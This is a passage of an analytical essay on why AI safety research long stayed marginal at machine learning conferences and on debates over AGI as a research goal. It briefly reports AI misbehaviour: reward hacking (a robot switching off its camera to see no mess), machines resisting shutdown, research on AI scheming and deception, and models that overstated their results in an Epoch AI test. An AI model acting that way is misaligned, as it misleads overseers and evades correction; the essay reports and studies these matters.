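Amodei and colleagues illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. They also proposed experiments, many of them in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

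| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Worry about advanced AI | Experiment on present systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean | A powerful system destroys whatever its goal leaves out | An agent moves a block around vases that nobody has told it to spare |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess | A system takes control of its own reward | An agent gets the chance to tamper with what it sees |
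| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it cannot keep asking whose it is | People cannot check the work of a system more capable than they are | An agent learns a task but receives its reward on only a tenth of its attempts |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens | One mistake is too large to recover from | An agent explores a simulated world with disasters that it could foresee |
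| Distributional shift | Clean a factory floor as if it were an office | A system behaves well in tests and badly once it has real power | A speech recogniser trained on clear recordings has to notice when it is failing on noisy ones |

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace three of these problems to older arguments about superintelligence. They connect side effects to Bostrom's example of a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else, reward hacking to MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines, and scalable oversight to the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence. Safe exploration and distributional shift have weaker links to superintelligence, because engineers already worried about both in ordinary robots and software.

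Much of the original worry survived in research on side effects. Russell had argued that a capable program will sacrifice anything its goal omits. Amodei and colleagues asked whether a designer could discourage this in general, without listing everything the program should leave alone. The simplest method is to reduce a robot's reward according to how much the room has changed from its original state. But the robot then loses reward when anyone else moves a chair, so it has a reason to stop them. A better method compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This fails when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because doing nothing may then be the most destructive choice.

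They also considered penalising a robot's influence over its surroundings, measured by its "empowerment", which is roughly how much information its choice of action can carry about what happens next. A robot that can only press or not press a button has one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off power to a million homes. A robot that can put each of 20 fridge magnets on the left or the right (an invented example) has 2²⁰ possible outcomes, and so 20 bits. A penalty proportional to empowerment would be 20 times larger for the robot with the magnets than for the one that could cause the blackout.

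Anyone trying to limit a superintelligence would face these difficulties, and a student could study them in a simulated room. Other parts of the original worry nearly disappeared. Russell thought it important that a machine might resist being switched off, but Amodei and colleagues mention this only in passing, as "an interesting problem in its own right".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" may have kept superintelligence in the background to avoid putting readers off, as Hendrycks later said he and his co-authors had done with existential risk. But the reason the paper gave is good. An experiment with a vase can fail, and a reviewer can check the result, which is hard to do with an argument about superintelligence. The introduction also named the extreme scenarios, which people afraid of the subject probably wouldn't have done.

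Some critics wanted the list to focus more on present-day harms. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the problems with real-world cases and emphasizes aspects of those cases that existing frameworks do not address well.

### Workshops, tracks and the example of fairness

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds that the number of safety publications has grown increasingly fast since 2016. Words such as "robust", "control", "agent" and "explore" stand out in their titles and abstracts because many are about safe reinforcement learning.

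Some of this work reached the major conferences through workshops, as deep learning had. A workshop has its own organisers and reviewers, so they don't need to persuade the main programme committee that the subject belongs at the conference. ICML and NIPS both hosted workshops called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" in 2016, and AAAI's SafeAI workshop began in 2019. AAAI then added special tracks to its main conference, for safe and robust AI in 2023 and for AI alignment in 2025. Papers in these tracks count as full conference papers, so they help young researchers more than workshop papers do.

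Fairness researchers had started earlier. They study, for example, whether a program that analyses faces makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. They held a workshop at NIPS in 2014 and in 2018 started their own conference, now called FAccT (the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). FAccT published 70 papers in 2020 and 206 in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences.

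Like AGI researchers before them, fairness researchers founded their own conference, but they also kept publishing at the mainstream ones. Silva and Oduro count fairness as part of AI ethics, along with privacy, accountability and similar subjects. From 2020 to 2022, about 60% of ethics papers appeared at the general machine learning and language conferences, and 40% at the three conferences devoted to ethics.

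In 2020 the ten conferences accepted 318 papers on ethics and 34 on AI safety. Reviewers were therefore willing to accept papers about harm, but few of those papers were about highly capable systems. A norm against discussing AGI could explain this, but so could a difference in evidence. Fairness researchers had measured the errors of programs already in use, including a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care, while there was no comparable record of machines escaping human control.

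The acceptance of fairness research did not necessarily help safety researchers, because the two groups rarely worked together. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorships and found that 83% of collaborations were within a single group, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two groups. They suspect that one cause of this divide is a belief among ethics researchers that talk of distant catastrophes distracts from present harms.

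### When NeurIPS required authors to discuss harm

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. This gave authors who had been afraid to bring up risks an official reason to do so.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out, some with only "Not applicable". A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

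Ashurst and colleagues also listed the 30 most frequent words related to effects on society. "Bias" and "biases" together appeared 641 times, "privacy" 403 times and "safety" 202 times. "Existential", "extinction" and "superintelligence" were not on the list. For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) closely read a sample of 300 statements. Bias came up in 24% of them, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and effects on work in 6%. Efficiency came up in 30%, usually as a benefit.

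The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Ashurst and colleagues report that it had detailed sections on misuse, fairness and energy use. OpenAI was founded to build AGI, but the statement dealt mostly with effects that researchers could already observe or test.

The requirement was a poor test of what authors believed, so it is weak evidence that most of them did not have catastrophe in mind even when they had permission to discuss it. Authors had to describe the impact of one paper, and very few papers on, say, faster optimisation could plausibly cause a disaster by themselves. They had little guidance and no reward for a thoughtful answer. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority spent less than two hours on their statements. People in a hurry tend to write about familiar risks, which by then included privacy and bias.

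In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asks whether authors have discussed possible negative effects. Any such discussion now counts towards a paper's page limit, which the statements had not.

### How many safety papers there are

Counts of safety research depend heavily on the definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University notes in its account of how it defines AI safety that there is no standard definition. ETO's own is very broad. *The state of global AI safety research* explains that ETO's clusters of safety research include algorithmic fairness and gender bias. Silva and Oduro define safety research narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller searched for safety and ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove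 irrelevant papers.

| Count | Research covered | Safety papers | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | All AI research with an English title and abstract, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 that mix safety and ethics | 2.8%, or 3.4% with the mixed papers |
| Silva and Oduro | 10 conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |

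The broadest definition produces the lowest share because ETO compares safety papers with all AI research, including much work that never appears at a major conference. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that the yearly number of safety articles quadrupled between 2018 and 2023. ETO's newer figures by country imply a total of about 56,000 articles from 2019 to 2024.

Silva and Oduro found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers at the conferences in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. In 2025 there were 1,282 of them, slightly more than the 1,213 papers on ethics, and any regular reviewer could expect to come across the subject.

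But very few of these papers are directly about catastrophe. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a network), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training together account for 72% of them. Over the six years, Silva and Oduro found 14 papers mainly about scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 on testing for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling systems that might be untrustworthy and one on biological risk. That is 28 of 69,290 papers, or about one in 2,500.

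The true number of papers motivated by fear of catastrophe is probably higher. Silva and Oduro used language models to assign each paper a single main topic based on its title and abstract. An interpretability researcher may hope to catch a deceptive machine but write an abstract about something else, especially if there is a norm against mentioning such hopes. Some safety work also never becomes a conference paper. Semafor points out that technology companies would argue that they build safety into their products.

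### How a norm could have reached researchers

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal tried to explain why technical researchers wrote so little about existential risk. They said they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed it explicitly and at length, though they knew of agendas on closely related problems, including *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014).

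They suggested four reasons for this. Existential safety involves so many people, present and future, that it is a difficult goal for any one researcher. Computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do. Most of the relevant research also helps with smaller problems, which researchers use as examples because they are more concrete. And people first heard of the risk through science fiction, which deterred some academics. Only the science fiction association closely resembles a reputational penalty. The other reasons could have kept existential risk out of papers even if nobody had found it embarrassing.

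Critch and Krueger also treated poor discussion as a danger in its own right, because a field that cannot talk about a risk will probably not manage it well. They described four ways discussion could fail. Too many false alarms could make people stop listening. The subject could become tied to political parties, as climate change has. Researchers could start keeping findings secret because they consider them dangerous. Or the subject could sound too much like a film for anyone to take it seriously. Critch and Krueger wanted someone to check whether AI researchers felt comfortable giving their honest views to one another and to the public.

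Some of the cited evidence comes from climate science. It includes work arguing that climate scientists may systematically understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist, and that concerns about reputation and politics can affect which problems scientists choose. This makes similar effects in AI more plausible, but it is not evidence that they occurred.

For AI, the best evidence concerns self-censorship. Hendrycks has described it in his own work, although it changed his arguments for the research more than the research itself.

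Most of the evidence about reviewers comes from the history of neural networks, where Bengio remembers papers being rejected because of their topic. Even without such prejudice, a safety paper in 2020 would have been at a disadvantage. Only 34 of that year's 6,946 accepted papers were about safety, so a typical safety paper would have gone to reviewers who had never written one. They might not have seen why the problem mattered or what was new about the solution.

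Hiring could have made this worse. Students who needed papers at the major conferences had good reason to avoid a subject with so few papers there, whatever hiring committees thought of AGI. What supervisors did is less clear. Ng discouraged students from trying to build machines that think like people, but that advice concerned a research goal, not risk. At least one young researcher, Krueger, did write about extinction under a well-known university's name while at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.

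*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) catalogues objections to worrying about AI. One, which he calls "Keep it Quiet", is that public talk of risk could lead to regulation, lost grants and another AI winter. He reports that after he and a co-author wrote about people deliberately building malevolent AI, some senior researchers contacted them with concerns about how the publication might affect AI's development and funding. The objections he had yet to analyse include a fear that important AI researchers would retaliate.

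Yampolskiy describes senior researchers who worried that they would lose funding by admitting to danger, whereas Drew McDermott had worried in 1984 that researchers would lose it by promising too much. The senior researchers' worry connects AI winters to silence about risk more directly than most other evidence does. However, Yampolskiy does not say who they were, how many there were or whether they asked for any change. He also collected objections without counting how often people made them, so we can't tell from his catalogue how common the fear of another winter was.

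Most of the objections Yampolskiy lists concern technical matters or priorities rather than fear. Thirteen are technical, such as "We can Always just Turn it Off" and "Superintelligence is Impossible". Five concern priorities, including "Too Far", which holds that superintelligence is hundreds of years away. Yampolskiy, who believes the risk is real, compares some sceptics to people who deny climate change and answers most of their arguments in a few sentences. To the objection that "AI Safety Can't be Done Today", he replies that safety researchers, himself included, have published a great deal. This does little to answer Ng, who doubted that such work would be productive.

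People who wanted more work on the risks, such as Musk, also provided money. Silva and Oduro cite an account in which safety researchers formed a community mainly outside universities, with its own funders. Researchers who accepted such funding may have depended less on a conference committee's approval.

### Why Bengio and Hinton changed their minds

Bengio, one of the most honoured people in the field, explained why he came late to the subject of AI risk in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from August 2023. He wrote that for most of his career he had not thought about harmful uses of his research, because the work was purely academic and his results had seemed "so far from human capabilities". He now thought he had been "wrong and short-sighted", and that he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control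 of superhuman AI.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio says that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade and had discussed risks such as discrimination and the concentration of power. Time reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust his views. He told the magazine how hard it was to realise that work he had thought would be good for humanity "may actually be catastrophic". This suggests that people might also avoid thinking about the risk because accepting it would mean rethinking their life's work, which can be painful even if no colleague finds out.

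Hinton had thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to the television station WRTV. The Decoder reports that he changed his mind after studying the large language models of Google and OpenAI. In May 2023 he left Google, where he had worked since 2013, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. He was 75, and he gave his age as another reason for leaving, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

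Neither Bengio nor Hinton blamed other researchers' opinions in these explanations, which supports the view that people ignored the risks because capable machines seemed far away. But both men had won the Turing Award and had little to fear from a reviewer. A doctoral student with the same doubts in 2015 might have given a different explanation.

### Was there anything to study?

Safety researchers may have published little before about 2020 because they had little to experiment on. They had no system that could hold a conversation, write useful programs or mislead a person in any interesting way. Their choice of topics supports this explanation. Earlier safety work drew heavily on reinforcement learning, when the most impressive agents played games. Later, as Silva and Oduro observe, researchers moved towards attacking and constraining language models. The recent papers on getting a chatbot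 to ignore its safety training, for example, could only be written once chatbots had such training.

A lack of capable machines does not explain everything. Interpretability is now the largest safety topic, but researchers could have studied the inside of a network at any time after 2012, when networks became good at recognising photographs. Theoretical work on how an ideal agent would reason needs no machine, yet Silva and Oduro found only 37 such papers in six years. Reviewers may have had good reason to reject that work, since theories about machines that do not exist are hard to check.

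Opinion also changed well before publication did. In the 2022 survey by Grace and colleagues, most conference authors already wanted safety research to get more priority, but a year later safety papers were still only 1.5% of the total. Fear may have kept researchers from doing this work, but people often support work that they would rather put off or leave to someone else.

Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that some people consider worthwhile but that scientists and their funders do not pursue. The concept fits the complaint about AI risk well, but it is hard to use as evidence. Unwritten papers leave no trace, and every field leaves most possible research undone, usually because something else looks more promising. To show that a norm was responsible, researchers would need to compare subjects that were equally easy to study but differed in how strongly people associated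 them with AGI.

GPT-3 appeared in 2020, before most researchers were comfortable discussing AGI. If researchers had only been waiting for a capable system, safety papers should have increased soon afterwards, but the large jump came in 2024. This timing counts somewhat against the lack of capable machines as a full explanation. However, OpenAI did not release GPT-3 for download, so most academics could not have studied it closely. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the public warnings of 2023 came so close together that yearly totals cannot separate their effects.

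ICLR's records would allow a better comparison, because the conference publishes its reviews, including those of many papers it rejects. Researchers could check whether safety papers that mentioned AGI or extinction got lower scores than other safety papers from the same year on the same kind of system. They would have to allow for differences in quality, and they would learn nothing about people who never submitted a paper.

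"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, reviewed earlier research on five problems. It found a sizeable literature on safe exploration and distributional shift, the two problems with the weakest links to superintelligence, and less on side effects and reward hacking, which had stronger links. A norm against talk of AGI would produce this pattern. The paper suggested instead that earlier researchers had seldom run into side effects and reward hacking because these become serious only when agents and their surroundings are complex.

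These explanations predict different histories after 2016. By then, agents that learned to play video games were complex enough to score points in ways their designers had not intended. If researchers had lacked only suitable systems, papers on reward hacking should have begun to catch up with papers on safe exploration within a few years. If the association with superintelligence had put them off, the gap should have lasted until about 2023, when eminent researchers began to discuss the subject openly.

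## AGI at the conferences in 2024 to 2026, and the charge of groupthink reversed

On 3 December 2025, Rich Sutton gave an invited talk at NeurIPS titled "The Oak Architecture: A Vision of SuperIntelligence from Experience". Sutton had shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In his abstract, he complained that AI had become a huge industry and "to an extent it has lost its way". He wants agents that keep learning for as long as they run.

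Oak is his design for such an agent. The agent picks a feature of its experience, such as being close to a door, and sets itself the task of bringing it about. It learns a way of acting that does so, learns to predict where acting that way leads, and uses the predictions to plan. It keeps repeating this process, so its knowledge should become more abstract over time. The agent also learns a separate step size for each weight, which controls how much a new experience changes that weight.

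Nearly ten years earlier, researchers had complained that AAAI gave Bostrom a platform to discuss superintelligence. In May 2026 Sutton made his case again to a packed lecture hall at MIT. The student newspaper, The Tech (2026), called him a contrarian because he considers large language models a "dead end" for superintelligence. Pursuing superintelligence was apparently not controversial in itself. His talk could mean that the old norm has gone, or only that a Turing Award winner is secure enough to ignore it.

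### Two titles and a question in the corridor

AGI still seemed to be a marginal subject at the same conference. Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in December 2025 that only two of the 5,630 papers there had "AGI" in the title, and that more than a quarter of 115 researchers polled did not know what the letters stood for.

The pollster was almost certainly leogao (2026), who posts under that name on LessWrong and described the project in *My hobby*. On a walk with friends in late 2024, leogao claimed that half the people at NeurIPS wouldn't know what AGI is, then went to the conference and asked random people what the letters stood for. Of 38 people, 24 knew (63%). Some of them wondered whether such a basic question was a trick. Others guessed "artificial generative intelligence", and one guessed "Amazon general intelligence". A year later leogao repeated the experiment with 115 people,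 the number Reisner gives.

The 2024 figure is imprecise. The standard error of a proportion *p* in a random sample of *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.63 × 0.37/38), or about 0.078. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 15 percentage points, so the true share could be from 48% to 78%. Leogao's guess of half is just inside that range. For the 2025 poll, the margin is about eight points. The share who knew seems to have risen by about ten points between the two polls, but the margin on that difference is about 17 points, so it may not have risen at all. These calculations also assume random samples, but the polls only reached people who were wandering round a conference hall and willing to talk to a stranger.

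Even a larger poll of this kind couldn't show a taboo on the term AGI, because people who have never heard of it can't be avoiding it. The polls are better evidence of indifference, since many people at NeurIPS work on optimisation, medical images or protein structures and may go years without needing the term. The polls also don't show how people who did know the term would treat a colleague who used it.

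Title counts have a different problem, because they leave out rejected papers. NeurIPS (2025) reports 5,290 accepted papers, slightly fewer than Reisner does, out of 21,575 submissions, an acceptance rate of 24.5%. Two acceptances for papers with "AGI" in the title would be about average if eight had been submitted. The same two would suggest strong hostility if 80 had been submitted, and would mean reviewers accepted every one if only two had been. The counts also miss papers whose authors removed the word before submitting.

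Reviewers accepted some papers that used the term "AGI". *AGI-Elo* (Sun et al., 2025), published at NeurIPS, rated models and tasks together and described the challenges remaining before "full AGI task mastery". It offered data sets, ratings and code, which reviewers know how to judge. Titles are a poor guide to subject matter, so a search for "AGI" in titles would probably have missed nearly all the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted in 2025.

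The conference has also changed so much that few people may be left to enforce a norm from 2010. That year, when Legg says people still rolled their eyes at AGI, 1,354 people attended. In 2025 about 24,500 came to San Diego alone, and the conference had 21,921 technical reviewers. Even if everyone who attended in 2010 had returned as a reviewer, they would have made up only 6% of the pool. Most younger reviewers cannot have learned the attitude by attending in 2010, though they could have picked it up from their supervisors.

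### What NeurIPS 2026 calls its subjects

NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris, according to the conference's August newsletter. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 477 workshop proposals, including 48 for Sydney. None of the 48 Sydney titles includes "AGI" or "superintelligence". The only one that includes "safety" is that of the third "Agents in the Wild" workshop, which covers safety and security.

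But a dozen of the 48 mention agents, including one on "agents that manage agents" and one on who verifies them. Four mention world models and two mention continual learning, which are among the things Sutton says a superintelligent agent will need. One workshop is on autonomous machine learning research, which is close to what the 2009 AAAI panel called an intelligence explosion.

An organiser could have avoided the grander words out of embarrassment, or just chosen a title that describes the subject. Bengio and LeCun put "towards AI" in a title in 2007, but most organisers in 2026 apparently don't feel the need to name so large a goal. Workshop reviewers' criteria included whether a proposal suited NeurIPS and how good its organisers were. Reviewers prejudiced against AGI could have used these criteria to reject proposals, but the criteria aren't evidence that they did.

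Machine learning conferences also readily feature critics of AGI talk. ICML (2026) had an invited speaker who co-wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, and a year earlier it published a paper urging the whole field to stop aiming at AGI.

### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that machine learning now takes AGI much too seriously, whereas most people who earlier complained of groupthink in the field thought it took AGI too lightly. The sixteen authors come from universities, non-profits and companies, including Google. Their position paper describes six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each trap worse.

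They call one trap the "illusion of consensus", in which people who use the same word assume they share a goal. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". Yet OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate $100 billion in profits. A system that did everybody's job but was free to use would meet the charter's definition and fail the profit test. A very good advertising system might pass the profit test without meeting the charter's definition.

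One reply is to write a better definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception, using tests adapted from human psychology. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 58%, with very poor results for long-term memory. The 33 authors include Bengio, the prominent sceptic Gary Marcus, and Steve Omohundro, who spoke at the first AGI conference in 2008. On their podcast, Bender and Hanna objected that the definition assumes people and machines can be placed on a single scale.

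Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves offer a stronger reply, pointing out that researchers also disagree about what "privacy" and "fairness" mean, and that such disagreement can be healthy. Fairness researchers have built a successful field despite having incompatible mathematical definitions. So the dispute over AGI's definition is a reason for researchers to state which one they are using, but not by itself a reason to stop their work.

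Another trap is "supercharging bad science". When a goal is vague, almost any result can count as progress towards it. For example, one paper treated a model's ability to connect objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination". Researchers may also find something interesting in an exploratory experiment and write it up as though they had set out to test it. AGI makes this easier because nobody knows what result would count against a claim about it.

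The criticism is fair, but working towards AGI doesn't have to produce bad science. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct or incorrect whatever its makers call their company's goal. This example also partly supports the critics, because the problem was the kind of specific target they recommend.

The critics also warn against "presuming value-neutrality", and one of their examples is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. Someone had to choose that measure's weighting towards simple environments, even though it looks like pure mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues had to make a similar choice when they combined ten abilities into one percentage. But nobody who designs a measure can avoid such choices, whether it is a fairness benchmark or a medical test. Legg and Hutter at least published theirs as a formula that anyone could criticise.

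In a "goal lottery", a goal wins because of money, fashion or luck. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite as an example the long neglect of deep learning, partly through gatekeeping, while industry invested heavily in expert systems. This history shows that a field can bet too heavily on one approach, as the critics fear it is doing now. It also shows that reviewers can turn away ambitious work for reasons that later look bad, which is the lesson an AGI researcher of 2005 would have drawn.

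"Generality debt" is a play on technical debt, the extra work programmers create for themselves later by taking shortcuts now. Developers who promise a system for every purpose can put off deciding what it is for, which leaves engineers with no normal operating conditions to test it under. The critics list eight meanings of "generality" in the literature and say that most papers using the word don't define it. The testing problem seems to me their most practical point, and a better definition of AGI would not solve it. The usual answer is that developers can still test a general system one use at a time, but that works only as long as they can list the uses.

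The last objection is "normalized exclusion". AGI is supposed to affect everybody, but the people who set the goal belong mostly to a few companies with enormous computers. Psychologists, who have studied intelligence for generations, are often left out. This is true, but it would be nearly as true if the same companies were pursuing another goal, such as better advertising. The critics claim only that AGI makes exclusion worse, and they don't measure by how much.

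The whole paper has the same weakness. It documents six problems found across AI research and argues that AGI talk makes them worse, but it doesn't compare work that aims at AGI with similar work that doesn't. Those who say that a taboo on AGI held back safety research have much the same gap in their evidence.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend specific goals, many goals instead of one, and a larger group of people choosing them. They consider the objection that researchers could keep AGI as the goal and define it better, and admit they "cannot rule out" that some such efforts would succeed. But they think so many hopes and fears are attached to the word that even careful researchers will end up adding to the hype. If researchers insist on an overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. However, people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as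 they disagree about intelligence, so this goal would fall into the first trap.

AGI was also probably never most researchers' main goal. *Research Community Perspectives on “Intelligence” and Large Language Models* (2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers in machine learning, language, cognitive science and related fields. Only 16.2% saw developing intelligent systems as a research goal, and 29% considered current language systems intelligent. This suggests that most of "the AI research community" was already following the advice Blili-Hamelin and colleagues addressed to it.

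### The wrong nightmares

A few hours after Sutton's talk, the Princeton sociologist Zeynep Tufekci presented "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" in the same hall. Nearly 10,000 people came, according to Princeton University's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025).

Tufekci argued that people who expect doom and people who expect paradise make the same mistake, because both treat AGI or superintelligence as the decisive moment. Generative AI does not work like a human mind, and in her view, seeing it as a dim person slowly getting cleverer is like seeing a car as a carriage without a horse. The danger is that it makes difficult things easy, when societies use difficulty as evidence. A long, thoughtful letter used to show that somebody had spent time on it, and a video used to show that something had happened. "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence"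 can destroy such evidence well before anyone builds AGI, if anyone ever does.

Her argument applies to the judgement of AGI papers. In the invented example of 20 serious researchers and 50 cranks, a competent paper was good evidence that its author was serious, because few cranks could write one. If AI tools let 80% of the cranks write papers that look competent, 18 such papers would come from serious researchers and 40 from cranks. The chance that a crank wrote any given one would rise from 22% to 69%, close to the 71% chance before anyone had read a paper. Reviewers would have to go back to judging people by reputation, or find a better test.

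The talk is less convincing as an objection to worrying about AGI. Society can face a loss of trust now and uncontrollable machines later, and solving one problem would not remove the other. Her comparison with cars doesn't help much either, because cars worked nothing like horses and still took over nearly all the work that horses did. Tufekci also said that the religious wars following the invention of printing killed proportionally more people than all later major wars and pandemics combined. This could be true only of the worst-affected parts of Europe, and historians would not blame printing alone. Her main point, that a technology can cause great upheaval without resembling a mind, doesn't depend on this claim.

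### Is AGI a conspiracy theory?

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an essay for *MIT Technology Review*, Heaven (2025) makes the charge most bluntly. Heaven calls a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality", and finds parallels between belief in AGI and conspiracy thinking. One clear parallel is that if nobody has agreed what AGI is, people who predict it can always move the date, and no failed prediction will count as a refutation.

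Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* adds that the definitions tend to suit the people who offer them. Its examples include OpenAI's charter, the $100 billion test, and Mark Zuckerberg, who has said that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". It also recalls that Sutskever used to lead chants of "Feel the AGI!" at OpenAI's office. Sutskever himself remembers the machine learning researchers of the 2000s as trapped in pessimism. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

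"Conspiracy theory" is a poor name for most of this, because conspiracy theorists believe that powerful people are hiding something, while DeepMind and OpenAI announced what they wanted to build. The existence of the human brain also counts against Heaven's charge that the dream has no connection with reality. AI Now's complaint may be historically accurate, since several people who feared AGI helped to found companies that pursue it. But a warning can help an industry and still be correct. The complaint also doesn't fit everyone who gives the warning, since Bengio came to it after decades of academic work.

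Heaven's point about moving dates is stronger, and some forecasters have made their predictions easier to refute. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" would cover everything human minds have achieved, such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. He also proposed a test in which a system would first have to pass a full set of ordinary human tasks. Teams with access to every detail of the system would then spend months looking for weaknesses, and the system would pass only if they found none.

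This is much more usable than Legg and Hutter's formula. Somebody would still have to choose the tasks and decide what counts as a weakness, but a company could clearly fail the test, which is not true of most definitions.

### The laboratories and the reviewers

The charge of groupthink fits companies better than it fits conferences. A laboratory whose founder has told investors that it will build AGI has a leader promoting a solution, and this was one of the best predictors of groupthink in Esser's historical cases. Its staff may well be insulated and alike too, since doubters are less likely to apply for a job there. Such companies also closely fit 't Hart's category of groups that agree because they see a great success within reach.

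Their views also differ from the public's. leogao, who had wondered how much of a bubble the San Francisco Bay Area is, later paid a polling company to ask Americans about superintelligent AI. Only 6% thought building it was a good idea, and 75% thought it was a bad one. The public could be wrong, and a poll about whether to build something is little evidence of whether it is possible.

The charge of groupthink lacks evidence that laboratory staff suppress doubts about AGI. A chant shows enthusiasm, but people can chant about things they have thought through. Coxon describes Anthropic executives who hide their fear from the press. This is a kind of self-censorship, but someone who is afraid of AGI does not doubt that it is coming. People who pursue AGI also disagree in public about how to reach it. Sutton, who works for the company Keen Technologies as well as a university, tells large audiences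 that the industry's main method is a dead end. A survey like the one Michael and colleagues gave language researchers would be a better test. It could ask laboratory staff when they expect AGI and when they think their colleagues expect it.

Reviewers also have less use for the term AGI than company leaders do. A reviewer has to decide whether a method works better than the alternatives, and a sentence on AGI doesn't help with that. A company leader asking for billions of dollars has to offer a goal big enough to justify the money, much as the founders of AI once needed to promise the Pentagon a spectacular success. Either group could behave this way without groupthink.

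The same people can write in both styles within a week. During NeurIPS 2025, the Sentient Foundation hosted the *Open AGI Symposium @ NeurIPS* (2025) as a side event in San Diego. The foundation put "AGI" in the event's name and also advertised that NeurIPS had accepted four of the foundation's papers. One talk was about a system for proving theorems.

If university researchers keep the term "AGI" out of their papers while companies plan around it, academic peer review has little influence over the pursuit of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that companies release important work as preprints, without review, and that no university can match their computing power. In AAAI's 2025 survey, most respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI, but companies could try it without their approval.

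### The results of 2026

In "Quantifying the mathocalypse", a December 2026 post on LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The systems that produced these results are hard to call unmoored from reality.

Mathematics is only one ability, and "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) is closer to Nilsson's employment test. It gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026). Nilsson's list also included manual jobs, which no remote worker can do, and completing 41.3% of projects falls well short of doing most desk jobs. But the best reported score rose by almost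 39 percentage points in about 13 months.

Other results favour the sceptics. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their results. Sutton could also point out that even a deep proof does not show that a system can learn from experience after its release.

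Legg's provisional estimate of the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 rose to 65%, according to "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" (Digg, November 2026). About a year earlier, he had given it a 50% chance over roughly two years. If the chance were the same each year, it would be about 29% a year (1 − 0.71² ≈ 0.5), and after a year without minimal AGI he should have given the remaining year 29%. He gave more than twice that, so he must have learned a good deal from the results of 2026 or have expected most of the progress to come late. Either way, he gave a forecast that others can check within 14 months, which believers in a myth do not usually do.

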